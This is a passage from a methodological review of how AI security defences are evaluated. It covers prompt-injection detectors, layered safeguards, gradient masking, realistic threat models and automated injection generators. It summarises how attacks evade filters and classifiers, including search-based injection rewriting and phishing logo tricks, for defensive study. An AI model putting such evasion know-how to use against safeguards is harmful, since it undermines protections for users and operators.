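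The researchers then fine-tuned one of these detectors on their own attack pages. This cut successful attacks to 0%, from 91.5% for one agent and 87% for the other. But when the researchers replaced the malicious pop-ups with legitimate notices, the false-alarm rate rose from 1.1% to 38.9% and 76.7%. The detector had apparently learned to flag pop-ups in general. Reporting only the attack results would have made the defence look completely successful.

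Reviews can also omit the false-positive rate. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) lists a high false-positive rate as a key limitation of prompt-injection detection, but the table gives no figure. A rate of 1% can be high for a system with a million requests, as in the earlier example, while a system with few users might tolerate 5%. A reviewer should copy the figure where there is one and write "not reported" where there isn't, because readers could mistake a blank for zero.

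### Access and code

Some defences need access to the model that a team may not have. Of the 41 prompt-injection defences, four change the model's parameters and three read its internal states during use. A team that reaches a commercial model only through the provider's interface usually can't use these seven, however well they work. Another 22 work from outside and need no changes to the agent, but seven require major changes to its structure. Ten of the 41 also need a person to write rules or approve actions, which is ongoing work that measurements of computing time don't include.

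Public code is a sign of feasibility because it shows that someone has at least built the defence. In *Landseer*, Sharma, Torres-Arias and colleagues (2026) examined 35 papers on defences for security, privacy, fairness and related aims. Eleven had no public code. The team set aside four more because they handled tabular data instead of images, and tried the remaining 20. Fourteen worked, some after small updates, and six had bugs the team could not fix. The success rate is therefore 70% of the defences tried but only 40% of the papers examined, so a reviewer who quotes either figure should state what it is a percentage of.

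A method may be practical even if its code fails to run. Sharma and colleagues drew on twelve years of publications, and old research code often depends on software libraries that have since changed. Working code also doesn't guarantee that a defence needs little computing power. Checking whether code runs is mainly useful for estimating how much work a team would have to do before it could test the defence's practicality. For that estimate, recording that code is public isn't enough. It helps to record when somebody last ran it and whether it reproduced the published result, for which Sharma and colleagues accepted a difference of up to 3%.

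### Combining defences

A deployed system usually faces several kinds of attack, so a team may need several defences at once. Duddu, Zhang and Asokan (2024), in *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts*, identify two ways in which a later defence can make an earlier one ineffective. It may overwrite changes that the earlier one made, or it may remove a weakness that the earlier one deliberately uses. For example, some owners plant a backdoor in their model as a watermark, so that they can later prove that a copy is theirs. Adversarial training can suppress the backdoor, and the owner then loses that proof.

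A common rule of thumb is to combine defences only if they act at different stages, such as before, during and after training. Duddu and colleagues tested this rule on 30 previously unstudied combinations, and it had a balanced accuracy of 36%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of working combinations and the share of failing combinations that are correctly identified, so random guessing would score 50%. Their own method, which checks whether either cause of conflict is present, scored 86%.

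Predictions of this kind still need testing. Sharma and colleagues ran more than 700 combinations of defences on one small image classifier and compared their results for 15 pairs with those of earlier studies. For three pairs, their results contradicted at least one earlier claim. They found, for instance, that adversarial training conflicts with a method for identifying stolen models, although Duddu and colleagues had predicted that the two would work together.

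Sharma and colleagues also found that the stage at which defences are applied, and their order, can affect the results. Removing suspicious examples from the data before adversarial training improved the results of both defences, but repairing the model after training led to a conflict. When a third defence was present, removing suspicious examples worked better before adding a watermark than afterwards. However, some of the smaller effects may be noise. The researchers count any change above 2% as interference, but describe differences of 3% between repeated runs as typical.

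Defences can also overlap, so that the second one mostly stops attacks that the first would have stopped anyway. Suppose two defences, each facing the same inputs, let through shares p₁ and p₂ of the attacks. The share that gets past both is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where ρ is the correlation between their failures. If each lets through 10% and they fail independently (ρ = 0), only 1% of attacks get past both. If ρ is 0.5, the share is 5.5%. A team that multiplied the two published figures would expect more than five times as much protection as it got.

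Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, tested seven safeguards around a language model, separately and together. One of them, a guard model that classifies prompts and responses, reduced attack success from 74% to 3% on its own. All seven together reduced it to 2.3%, but the difference between these two results was too small to distinguish from chance. Alotaibi and Ahmed also tested four pairs without the guard model, and no pair did better than its stronger member alone. Combining all six of the other safeguards helped somewhat. The best of them alone let through 65% of attacks and all six together let through 57%, which is more than the 47% expected from their separate results.

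The seven layers had a much larger effect on harmless requests. The undefended model refused 8 of 100 harmless prompts and the model with the guard refused 26. Alotaibi and Ahmed counted 60 prompts that the model refused with at least one safeguard used alone, but the complete stack refused 83, so 23 refusals appeared only when safeguards were combined. Two of the safeguards change how the model produces its answer. One adds instructions and the other takes a vote over altered copies of the prompt, so together they can cause refusals that neither causes separately. The target models were small and dated from 2023, and newer ones may well refuse less. Even so, a reviewer can't calculate how many harmless prompts a stack will refuse from the number each safeguard refuses alone.

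Simple detectors are easier to combine because they don't change each other's inputs. *LLMail-Inject* (2025), a prompt-injection challenge, tested its defences on 1,000 ordinary workplace emails, and each defence wrongly flagged between 0% and 5.7% of them. When an email was flagged if any defence flagged it, the false-positive rate was 10%. Independent errors would have produced a rate of about 14%, but the defences wrongly flagged some of the same emails. The paper still describes 10% as too high for real use.

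### Excluding costly defences or recording the cost

A reviewer can use feasibility to exclude defences at the start, or include them all and record how practical each one is. Excluding impractical defences early saves work and gives teams that need to protect a system a shorter list to consider. It also keeps out defences that achieve good security figures by making the system useless, such as a detector that catches every attack because it flags every input.

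The feasibility limit a reviewer chooses will suit some readers but not others. DeAction raised so many false alarms with the browser-use agent that most reviewers would reject it, while a team with a computer-use agent might want to investigate it further. The reviewer must also decide what to do with papers that don't report the figures needed to judge feasibility. Excluding them may remove feasible defences, but including them rewards authors who left out unfavourable figures.

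Early exclusion can also favour weak defences. The review of prompt injection measured eight defences. Excluding those that make the agent take more than one and a half times as long would remove Task Shield and Melon. Excluding those that greatly reduce task success would then remove Progent and Tool Filter. This would leave only the four text-level defences, which gave the least protection. A reader who saw only those four might think that researchers had tried nothing stronger.

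Defences can also become faster and cheaper to run. Early detectors for prompt injection often relied on a full language model, and later researchers reduced the delay by using much smaller models. A reviewer who had excluded the early detectors as too slow would have no record of the idea that later became practical. Cheaper computing also helps, but it may not reduce delay. If the price of running a model halves, Task Shield costs half as much, but the agent still takes three times as long as it would without it. A strict limit on computing could also exclude certified defences before anyone had weighed their guarantees against the computation they require.

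For most reviews, it is therefore better to include defences with demanding requirements, record the seven items and apply any limits at the end, where readers can change them. Excluding defences at the start makes sense when the review serves one organisation with a fixed constraint, such as no access to the model's parameters. Even then, the reviewer should list the excluded defences and the requirement that ruled each one out, so that someone can reconsider them if the constraint changes.

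## Real-world applicability as a selection criterion

Real-world applicability is how closely a test resembles the defence's intended deployment. A defence may need few resources and be easy to run even though its developers tested it only against an attacker that its users will never meet. Like feasibility, applicability varies between deployments. A test on pictures of animals may be good enough for an app that identifies pets, but it is poor evidence for a bank that checks identity photographs.

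Reviewers can compare a test with a deployment in four respects, shown here with the bank as the example:

| Respect | Question | At the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Could a real attacker get the same knowledge, access and number of attempts? | An impostor sees only "accepted" or "rejected" and has five attempts |
| Data | Could the altered inputs exist, and do the ordinary ones resemble real inputs? | Customers send phone photographs, some of them dark or blurred |
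| Whole system | Did the researchers test everything that an input passes through? | Software crops each photograph, and a clerk looks at doubtful ones |
| Consequences | Would success in the test cause harm in the deployment? | The impostor gains nothing if the checker mistakes him for a random stranger |

A paper's tests can match the deployment in one respect but not in another, for example by using real phone photographs but giving the attacker the model's parameters. Reviewers should therefore record the four respects separately, as they should with the costs of a defence.

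### Feature space and problem space

Many models receive only a numerical summary of the object they classify. A network intrusion detector, which looks for attacks in network traffic, usually receives a row of numbers for each connection, such as its duration and number of packets. The feature space is the set of all such rows. The problem space is the set of real objects these rows describe, such as traffic, programs or web pages. Pierazzi and colleagues observed in 2020 that real attackers work in the problem space, where physical and technical constraints limit what they can change.

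Let z be a real object and φ the program that converts it into features, so that the model receives x = φ(z). A feature-space attack looks for a small change δ that makes the model misclassify x + δ. A real attacker needs an object z′ that satisfies φ(z′) = x + δ and still does what the attacker wants. Such an object may not exist, and even if it does, it can be hard to find, because φ usually discards information and can't simply be run backwards.

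The two spaces almost coincide for digital images, because the pixels are the features and an attacker can set each one to any value. This may be why researchers who moved from images to other data sometimes overlooked the problem.

Vitorino and colleagues (2023), in *SoK: Realistic Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Intelligent Network Intrusion Detection*, give an example that uses a denial-of-service attack, in which the attacker ties up a web server by holding connections open. Two of the features are the shortest and longest gaps between packets, originally 20 and 30 seconds. The server closes any connection that has been silent for more than 30 seconds. An attack algorithm might alter the two numbers in any of these ways:

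| Shortest gap | Longest gap | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| 22 s | 28 s | Possible traffic that still ties up the server |
| 18 s | 32 s | Possible traffic, but harmless because the server closes the connection |
| 26 s | 24 s | Impossible, because the shortest gap is longer than the longest |

The model might misclassify all three rows. A researcher who fed them straight into it would then report three successes, although only one row describes a working attack. Vitorino and colleagues use "validity" to mean that an example follows the structure of the data, and "coherence" to mean that it fits the characteristics of its class, here a denial-of-service attack. The row with gaps of 26 and 24 seconds is invalid, while the row with 18 and 32 is valid but incoherent.

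Unrealistic examples can also make a defence look more effective than it is. A filter that rejects any row whose shortest gap exceeds its longest would stop the impossible example, but it would never stop a real attack. Vitorino and colleagues also warn that a model adversarially trained on unrealistic examples may learn characteristics that real traffic never has, which could make it less accurate and even amount to accidental poisoning. They don't measure how often this happens, and such training might still give some protection against realistic examples. A reviewer can tell whether it does only if a study also tests the trained model on valid, coherent attacks.

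The one exception to the validity rule is an attacker who has already broken into the detector and could write impossible numbers directly into its input. A paper that assumes such an attacker should state this in its threat model, because someone with that much access may have easier ways to do harm.

### How reviews have applied the criterion

Vitorino and colleagues followed PRISMA and retrieved 936 records on adversarial machine learning and intrusion detection. They accepted peer-reviewed papers in English from 2017 onwards, and excluded 139 records that did not apply their work to intrusion detection and 703 that presented no new method. This left 82 papers, and their references led to 16 more. Realism was the subject of the review but not an eligibility criterion, and the reviewers judged it only after they had chosen the papers.

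The novelty rule, applied only to titles and abstracts, removed three quarters of the records. According to the reviewers, these papers applied known methods to different datasets and contexts. Such a paper may add nothing to a catalogue of methods, but a review of which defences work should keep it, because it could contain the only test of a known defence on realistic traffic.

Vitorino and colleagues listed 26 attack methods that researchers had used on intrusion detectors and marked only five as potentially able to respect the constraints of a network. Two of the five came from image research, and the reviewers expect them to produce mostly harmless or impossible traffic, with an occasional realistic example by chance. The other three were built for this domain, but all three need to know which features the detector uses, and two also need many queries. The reviewers think a real attacker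 usually learns whether an example worked only after completing the whole cyber-attack. The best available methods therefore use fairly realistic data but make rather unrealistic assumptions about the attacker.

In *Functionality-Preserving Adversarial Machine Learning for Robust Classification*, McCarthy, Ghadafi and colleagues (2022) made realism part of their inclusion rule. A paper had to relate to functionality preservation, which means that an altered input still does its original job, as disguised malware must. They searched six databases and included 146 papers.

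The rule turned out to be loose. Many of the 146 papers are on images, where functionality is barely relevant. A separate table on functionality preservation in security lists 15 papers, and for two of these the reviewers note that functionality "is not reported". One of the two used the Fast Gradient Sign Method, which changes every feature, so it is unlikely to leave a working attack. A paper can "relate to" functionality even if nobody checked it. A stricter rule would require researchers to run the altered input and confirm that it still worked.

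Even so, the table shows that constrained attacks can still succeed. In one study, splitting, delaying and injecting packets within the rules of the network protocols cut a detector's detection rate by up to 70%. In another, about half of the adversarial examples succeeded even though the attacker could change only five randomly chosen features. A reviewer therefore can't assume that a defence is safe from realistic attackers just because its published tests were unrealistic.

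In *Adversarial Machine Learning in Industry*, Jedrzejewski, Thode and colleagues (2024) scored each study in their systematic review separately for academic rigour and practical relevance. All the studies scored high on rigour and low on relevance. Separate scores prevent readers from mistaking a careful experiment for a practical one. But if the reviewers had required high relevance for inclusion, they would have had no studies left to review.

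### What researchers test and what attackers do

For *Real Attackers Don’t Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) examined all 88 papers on attacks against machine learning, or defences against them, from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Of these, 63% used images, while only 5% dealt with malware, phishing or intrusion detection. Only 20% included experiments on a real machine-learning system. According to their conference slides, three of the papers gave a cost in money, and none counted the attacker's working time.

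The papers' descriptions of the attacker were also inconsistent. On their poster, Apruzzese and colleagues quote two papers with white-box attackers, only one of which has the training data. One black-box attacker has no substitute data, while another starts with trained models for the same task. A reviewer should record how each paper uses "white-box" and "black-box", as with "targeted".

To find out what real attackers do, Apruzzese and colleagues obtained data from a company that sells a detector of phishing pages, which imitate a trusted site to steal passwords. In July 2022 the detector processed hundreds of thousands of pages and marked 9,174 as uncertain. Two of the researchers looked through 4,600 of these until they found 100 that might be adversarial examples. The tricks were simple, such as blurring the logo (23 pages), cropping it (20) or changing the style of the company's name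 (25). They found no sign that anyone had used gradients.

This is good evidence that simple tricks are common, but weaker evidence that sophisticated ones are rare, because the researchers looked only at pages that left the detector uncertain. An attacker who used gradients would try to make the detector confident that the page was harmless, and such a page would never have reached the sample. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge a different problem, that nobody can reliably tell from a finished page how its author made it. They concede in their poster that attackers may be computing gradients without anyone being able to prove it.

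They also studied a 2021 competition in which contestants altered ten phishing pages to get past seven detectors. Four teams succeeded with every page and every detector:

| Final place | Queries | Time and method |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 320 | Two people, last submission on day 42 |
| 2nd | 343 | Not described |
| 3rd | 608 | One person, finished on day 12 |
| 4th | 9,982 | Apparently automated, probably with little human effort |

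Researchers often measure the effort an attack takes by the number of queries it uses. The winners used the fewest queries but were the last to finish. They spent some of the 42 days waiting for tactical reasons, so they worked less than that figure suggests, but they relied on extensive knowledge of web pages that most attackers would have to learn or buy. An attacker whose target allows unlimited queries might well prefer the fourth team's method.

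The competition was also easier for attackers than a real deployment would be, because each detector returned a probability for every page. At Facebook, a spammer has to pass four layers of checks, which look for automation, suspicious accounts, unusual activity and finally prohibited content. Researchers mostly attack deep-learning models of the kind found in the last layer. A spammer whose post disappears usually can't tell which layer caught it, and so learns little from each failure.

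Extra components can also weaken a system. Apruzzese and colleagues describe an attack on image recognition that exploits preprocessing, which changes the picture before it reaches the model. The model labels the changed picture correctly, so making the model more robust would not help.

### How often deployments meet the assumptions

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues asked 271 practitioners what an outsider could see or change in a system they worked on (*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, 2023). Only 4.1% reported enough access for a white-box evasion attack, which requires both the model and the ability to submit inputs. The share rose to 34.6% when access to the model was not required. Outsiders could access the training data in 6.6% of cases.

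The practitioners also reported how many queries an outsider could make. Grosse and colleagues compared the answers with the smallest number of queries that each of 11 black-box evasion papers needed:

| Queries | Practitioners who allow this many | Papers that need this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | – |
| Fewer than 100 | 16% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 5% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7% | 1 |
| More than 100,000 | 1% | 0 |
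| Unlimited | 16% | – |
| No answer | 19% | – |

They conclude that research concentrates on a range of query limits that is rare in practice. However, an attack that needs 1,000 queries also works on every system that allows more. The rows for 1,000 to 100,000, more than 100,000 and unlimited add up to 24% of practitioners. An attack that needs only 100 queries would reach 29%. Most deployments out of reach allow very few queries or none, so reducing the number needed from 1,000 to 100 brings few more within reach.

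Poisoning research looks less realistic. In 13 of the 16 poisoning papers analysed in an earlier survey, the attacks altered between 10% and 30% of the training data, and in the other three they altered more. Almost a third of the practitioners took no training data from public sources, and another fifth took less than 10%. Even where the public share is large, an attacker would control only some of it. However, 48.1% of practitioners fine-tuned models from third parties, and an attacker who tampers with such a model doesn't need to touch the company's own data.

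These answers cover the access that companies believe they allow, not access through stolen passwords, leaked models or dishonest employees. Grosse and colleagues accept that the real exposure may be larger. They recruited participants partly through personal contacts and online communities, so the percentages may not apply to industry in general.

### Which attacker should a test assume?

Some researchers conclude from this evidence that defences should be judged against real-world attackers, and others that they should be judged against the strongest attacker the threat model allows.

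The first argument for focusing on existing attackers is that most will never use a sophisticated method if they choose the cheapest one that works. Apruzzese and colleagues quote the head of AI at Sophos, a security company, who said that the expensive part is engineering a tool that produces many different attacks without leaving a recognisable trace, not computing an adversarial example.

Defenders have budgets as well. If a defence costs C a year and would prevent a loss L that otherwise has probability p of occurring that year, it pays for itself only when

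C < p × L

A defence that costs €40,000 a year and prevents a loss of €2 million is worth buying if the attack's yearly probability is above 2%. *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) uses a more detailed cost model and concludes that adversarial attacks are less probable in most business contexts. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes a similar case for network intrusion detection, where outsiders can't see the model's gradients and the system isn't designed to answer their queries. On this view, a defence that stops only attackers with limited knowledge is still valuable, because those are the attackers most companies face.

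The probability of an attack, p, is hard to estimate. *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, a survey of 139 practitioners, found no characteristic of an organisation that predicted whether it had been exposed to threats, so a company may struggle to tell whether its own p is 0.2% or 5%. How attackers behave now is also a poor guide to how they would respond to a new defence. They use simple tricks because those still work, and if a defence stops them, a more sophisticated attack may become the easiest one left. Supporters of realistic tests can reasonably advise a company to spend its security budget on the simple tricks first, but that advice doesn't help a reviewer judge how strong a defence is.

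The case for assuming the strongest attacker often starts with Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from nineteenth-century cryptography that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. McCarthy and colleagues apply the same reasoning to machine learning. They accept that attackers won't always have complete knowledge, but they expect well-resourced ones to obtain the details eventually. Attackers may not even need those details, because adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that an input that fools one model also fools another trained for the same task.

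The comparison with ciphers has limits. The owner of a leaked key can replace it within minutes, but a classifier has no separate key, so its owner may have to retrain it after a leak. Cryptographers can also insist on full disclosure because some ciphers stay secure under it and need little computation. If reviewers hold machine-learning defences to the same standard, they may reject all of them, including those that would stop most attacks in practice.

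Separating secrets from limits resolves part of the disagreement. The bank's rule of five attempts still works when the impostor knows about it, so relying on it doesn't violate Kerckhoffs' principle. A tester can give the attacker full knowledge of the design and still enforce the five attempts. The tester should then check whether the attacker can get around the limit. An impostor with 20 accounts has 100 attempts, and one who trains a copy of the model can practise on it without querying the bank.

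Frequent retraining is harder to classify. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) criticises earlier work on realistic attacks for ignoring that modern models keep changing. Retraining may make an attacker's copy of the model out of date, but an attacker who knows the schedule can build a new copy, and can also try to poison the new training data. It is safer to count retraining as protection only if a study has tested it against an attacker who adapts to it.

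### Does a strong test cover weaker attackers?

Supporters of strong tests also argue that a defence that survives the strongest attacker will survive the others. Let R(Φ) be the true robust accuracy when the attacker may use any alteration in the set Φ. If everything a real attacker can do is also allowed in the test, then Φ_real is contained in Φ_test and

R(Φ_test) ≤ R(Φ_real)

A robustness result can be correct but apply only to the alterations the test allows, and real attackers may use others. For example, a phisher who crops a logo changes far more pixels than most image tests permit, so robustness to tiny changes does not guarantee robustness to cropping.

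Experiments also give only an upper bound on R(Φ_test). Suppose the true robust accuracy is 40% within the limits of the test and 60% within the smaller limits of real attackers. If the researchers' attack misses many harmful inputs, they may report 70%, which is higher than either true value. Only a certified defence gives a dependable minimum for robust accuracy, and only for alterations within the certified limit.

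A strong attack is still more informative than a weak one. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025), which studies attacks that transfer between models, considers the objection that real attackers don't use gradients. It assumes that an attacker without gradients would search in much the same way, but choose candidate changes at random and keep the best. If that is right, a gradient-based test is a more efficient version of a realistic attack, and a defence that withstands it should also withstand the slower search. The assumption is reasonable for attackers who make many small changes to a file, but not for those who try something entirely different.

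### Automation and the cost of attacks

The remaining argument for strong tests is that attacks that are difficult now may become easy. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) concludes that a defence has to withstand future attacks as well as existing ones. Attackers already no longer have to implement the published algorithms themselves. McCarthy and colleagues list four free libraries for generating adversarial examples, released between 2016 and 2019.

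Supporters of realistic tests can reply that these libraries were available for years before the phishing study, and the phishers still blurred logos. Even with free software, turning an algorithm into a dependable tool still took engineering work, and the software did not give anyone access to a hidden model.

Automation weakens the engineering part of this reply. The fourth team in the phishing competition seems to have replaced human effort with thousands of automated queries in 2021. AI agents that write and test code could now do much of the engineering that the head of AI at Sophos called expensive. The phishing data come from 2022 and the survey of 271 practitioners from 2023, so neither can show how attackers behave when such agents are cheap.

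Automation reduces the skill and patience an attack requires, so it is risky to assume that attackers are inexperienced or will give up early. But it doesn't by itself reveal a model's parameters or raise an enforced limit on queries. Reviewers should therefore be more willing to accept a test that restricts the attacker's access than one that restricts the attacker's skill. They should also record the date of any evidence about the resources attacks require.

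### Applying the criterion in a review

As with feasibility, reviewers should usually record applicability rather than exclude papers that lack it, because leaving out a defence that was tested unrealistically would hide the need for a better test. They can be stricter about individual results. If a paper on intrusion detection never checks that its altered traffic could exist, its robust accuracy shouldn't appear next to figures from working attacks, although the paper can stay in the review.

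The most useful papers test several attackers. Apruzzese and colleagues praise a study of FlowLens, a system that identifies websites from network traffic, because its developers began with attackers who didn't know the system existed, then gave them more knowledge and capabilities. Such results can help readers on both sides of the dispute. Suppose a photograph checker has a robust accuracy of 85% against an impostor with five attempts, 60% against one who also has a similar model to practise on, and 20% against one who has the checker's own parameters. The bank can plan for the attacker it expects and see how much protection it would lose if the parameters leaked.

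## Why passing weak or known attacks shows little

Even with a realistic attacker and realistic data, a test can overstate a defence if the attacks in it are poor. The argument runs as follows:

1. A claim of robustness covers every attack that the threat model allows.
2. A test tries only a few of those attacks.
3. A real attacker may choose an attack after seeing the defence.
4. A passed test therefore gives only an upper bound on robustness.

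*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* points out that an attacker needs only one way past a defence, while the defender has to show that there is none. Random testing does little to show this. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails once in a billion random cases. A million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure, but an attacker who looks for it may find it much sooner.

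Withstanding published attacks is also weak evidence that a defence would withstand an attacker who has seen it. Researchers developed and tuned those attacks against earlier defences, so Carlini and colleagues expect even the best attacks to work badly, or fail, against some new defences.

### The upper bound

Let s(x, a) be 1 if the classifier still labels input x correctly after attack a, and 0 if it doesn't. For n inputs and a set of attacks A, the measured robust accuracy is

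R̂(A) = (1/n) Σₓ min s(x, a), with the minimum over all a in A

An input counts as correct only if every attack in A fails on it. Adding another attack b can turn a 1 into a 0 but never a 0 into a 1, so

R̂(A ∪ {b}) ≤ R̂(A)

True robust accuracy uses the same formula, but its set contains every permitted attack, so it can't be higher than any figure measured on these inputs.

Take five photographs that a classifier labels correctly when nobody interferes:

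| Attacks tried | Photographs that fool the classifier | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2 | 60% |
| B | 2, 3 | 60% |
| A and B | 1, 2, 3 | 40% |
| One fitted to the defence | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 0% |

If two attacks each fool 40% of inputs, a paper that reports them separately would show 60% robust accuracy twice, and a reader could easily take 60% as the worst case. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend finding the worst result for each input before averaging. If a paper doesn't give results for each input, a reviewer can still work out a range, because the share of inputs that at least one attack fools lies between the highest single success rate and the sum of the rates. Here, that share is between 40% and 80%, so robust accuracy against both attacks is between 20% and 60%.

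### Gradient masking

Most strong attacks on image classifiers follow the gradient, which shows how the model's error would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker. Gradient masking makes this information useless, so the attack fails even though images that fool the model still exist. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* describes three common causes.

Some defences contain a step that is not differentiable, so it has no usable gradient. If a defence rounds every pixel to one of eight brightness levels, a tiny change to a pixel usually disappears in the rounding, so the gradient is zero. A slightly larger change moves the pixel to the next level and may still fool the model.

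Other defences use randomness, for example by randomly shifting or resizing each picture before classifying it. The gradient then changes from run to run, so an attack that calculates it only once may follow a direction that doesn't work on the next run. An attacker can often solve this by averaging the gradient over many runs.

Gradients can also vanish or explode when a defence processes a picture many times in a row, which makes them of little use to an attack. The overall gradient is roughly the product of one factor per round. After 50 rounds, it is about 10⁻¹⁵ of its original size if every factor is 0.5, and about 10¹⁵ times its original size if every factor is 2.

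Developers often mask gradients by accident, but some do it on purpose. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* examines a defence that keeps only the k largest values in each layer of the network and sets the rest to zero. A small change to the picture can change which values are largest, so the output changes abruptly and the gradient no longer gives an attack a useful direction.

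A reviewer can often spot gradient masking in a paper's own results. A multi-step attack should do better than a single-step one, and an attack that uses gradients should do better than one that doesn't. Success should rise as the limits on the attack are relaxed, and reach 100% when there are none. If random search finds adversarial examples that a gradient-based attack missed, the gradient-based attack isn't working properly. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) reports such a sign in the original tests of the Sabre defence, where robust accuracy was higher under 100 steps of Projected Gradient Descent than under one step of the Fast Gradient Sign Method.

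The absence of these signs proves little. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn that researchers have started to treat the signs as a conclusive test, although some defences mask gradients without showing them. They are mainly concerned with defences that add random noise. Carlini and colleagues note that randomness is also the most common reason gradient-free attacks fail, so comparing them with gradient-based attacks may show nothing unusual because neither kind works.

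### Overfitting to known attacks

A defence can also pass a test because its developers fitted it to the attacks in that test. The clearest case is adversarial training when the developers train and test with the same attack. The model may learn to stop that attack, perhaps by masking its gradients, while other attacks still work. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* found that several defences combined with adversarial training were less robust than adversarial training alone. If the attack used in training often fails to find adversarial examples, the model doesn't learn to resist stronger attacks.

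Developers can overfit to a set of attacks without training on them. Suppose a team tries 20 versions of a prompt-injection filter on the same list of 100 injections, and each version lets through half of all injections in the long run. If the versions make independent errors, the best one will typically let through only about 41 of the 100. The team would probably publish that version and its score, but the same version would let through about 50 on a new list of 100. The problem is likely to be worse in practice, because the team can also adjust each version to the wording of the injections that got through.

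The same can happen with an attack that was once adaptive. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* found that researchers often reuse an attack that defeated an earlier defence without considering how to change it for the new one. Because the attack was designed for the earlier defence, it is only a known attack against the new one.

Fixed lists of prompts make overfitting especially easy in tests of language models, because anyone can replay them and developers can train on them. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, compared their own defence, also called PIPETTE, with two others that train a model to ignore injected instructions. They used five fixed attacks on 420 cases, each a user's task paired with an attacker's. On 40 cases, they also ran two search attacks, which rewrite an injection after each failure and make up to about 250 attempts. These are the attack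 success rates:

| Model | Defence | Fixed attacks, average | More successful search attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 13.5% | 17.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Meta-SecAlign | 0.8% | 12.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | PIPETTE | 0.4% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | None | 17.7% | 70% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | SecOPD | 0.5% | 30% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | PIPETTE | 0.5% | 5% |

The two columns can't be compared directly, because He and colleagues chose the 40 cases from those where fixed attacks had already worked on another, undefended model. But the fixed attacks give almost no reason to choose between SecOPD and PIPETTE, while the search attack succeeded in 12 of the 40 cases against one and 2 against the other.

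PIPETTE's figures are also upper bounds on its robustness. He et al. call the two search attacks "iterative-adaptive", but both ran with their public prompts and no instructions specific to PIPETTE. An attack designed for PIPETTE might well do better.

### Attack count and coverage

Withstanding thousands of attacks shows little about a defence if the attacks are all alike. In the example with five photographs, ten more attacks that fool only photographs 1 and 2 would leave the result for attack A at 60%. Carlini and colleagues note that the Basic Iterative Method is almost the same as Projected Gradient Descent except for its starting point. Testing a defence against both shows much less than testing it against one of them and an attack that works differently.

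Researchers who test image classifiers often use AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, one of which doesn't need gradients. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) used it for its variety, its fixed settings and its automatic checks that each attack has run long enough. That makes it a better test than four versions of the same attack. But AutoAttack has been public since 2020, so developers can design a defence specifically to resist it. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021) also warns that the attacks in such collections may fail in ways that are hard to notice.

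He et al. studied the difference between count and coverage with two automated attack tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith. Each tool trains a language model to write prompt injections and rewards it when one works. They ran both tools against Qwen3-4B, a small language model, in 560 practice cases and saved every successful injection. PISmith succeeded at least once in 69% of the cases and collected 7,132 injections, while RL-Hammer succeeded in 33% and collected 4,282.

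They then trained one copy of the model on each collection and tested both copies with three attacks that neither had seen, again in 40 selected cases. They repeated this with a second way of training and a second model, Llama-3.1-8B. The table gives the number of cases, out of 40, in which the most successful of the three attacks worked:

| Model | Training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks |
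|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 |
| Qwen3-4B | Imitating correct behaviour | 6 | 5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Imitating correct behaviour | 6 | 8 |

The larger collection produced the weaker defence in three of the four comparisons, but this is weak evidence. For Llama-3.1-8B, the collections were almost the same size (1,783 and 1,671 injections), and the results differed by one case in one comparison and two in the other. For Qwen3-4B, where the sizes did differ, each collection produced the weaker defence once. The result therefore rests largely on a difference of 19 cases against 11, which falls just short of significance at the usual 5% level in a simple test that treats the two groups as independent.

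Training on more attacks doesn't make a defence worse, either. A third tool, which He and colleagues built to look for new kinds of attack, gathered 8,299 injections for Qwen3-4B, the largest collection for that model. Training on these gave the strongest defence with both methods, with 8 and 1 successful attacks out of 40. The size of a collection therefore doesn't reliably indicate how useful it is.

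He and colleagues think coverage explains at least part of the difference. PISmith and RL-Hammer both encourage variety, but they measure it by wording, so a tool can score well by rephrasing an attack that already works. The researchers measured coverage by having one language model sort the successful injections by strategy and another rate, from 0 to 1, how well the strategies found so far explained a set of unseen attacks. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.2 and PISmith's stopped improving early, while the third tool's reached about 0.6.

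This explanation is plausible but not proven. He and colleagues haven't compared the ratings with human judgements, and they don't claim that coverage is the only cause. But other researchers share their concern. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) notes that a tool rewarded only for success can keep rewriting one approach, and *AutoPI* (2026) recommends reporting coverage as well as the attack success rate. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* advises buyers to ask how many distinct techniques a vendor tested.

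### Two objections

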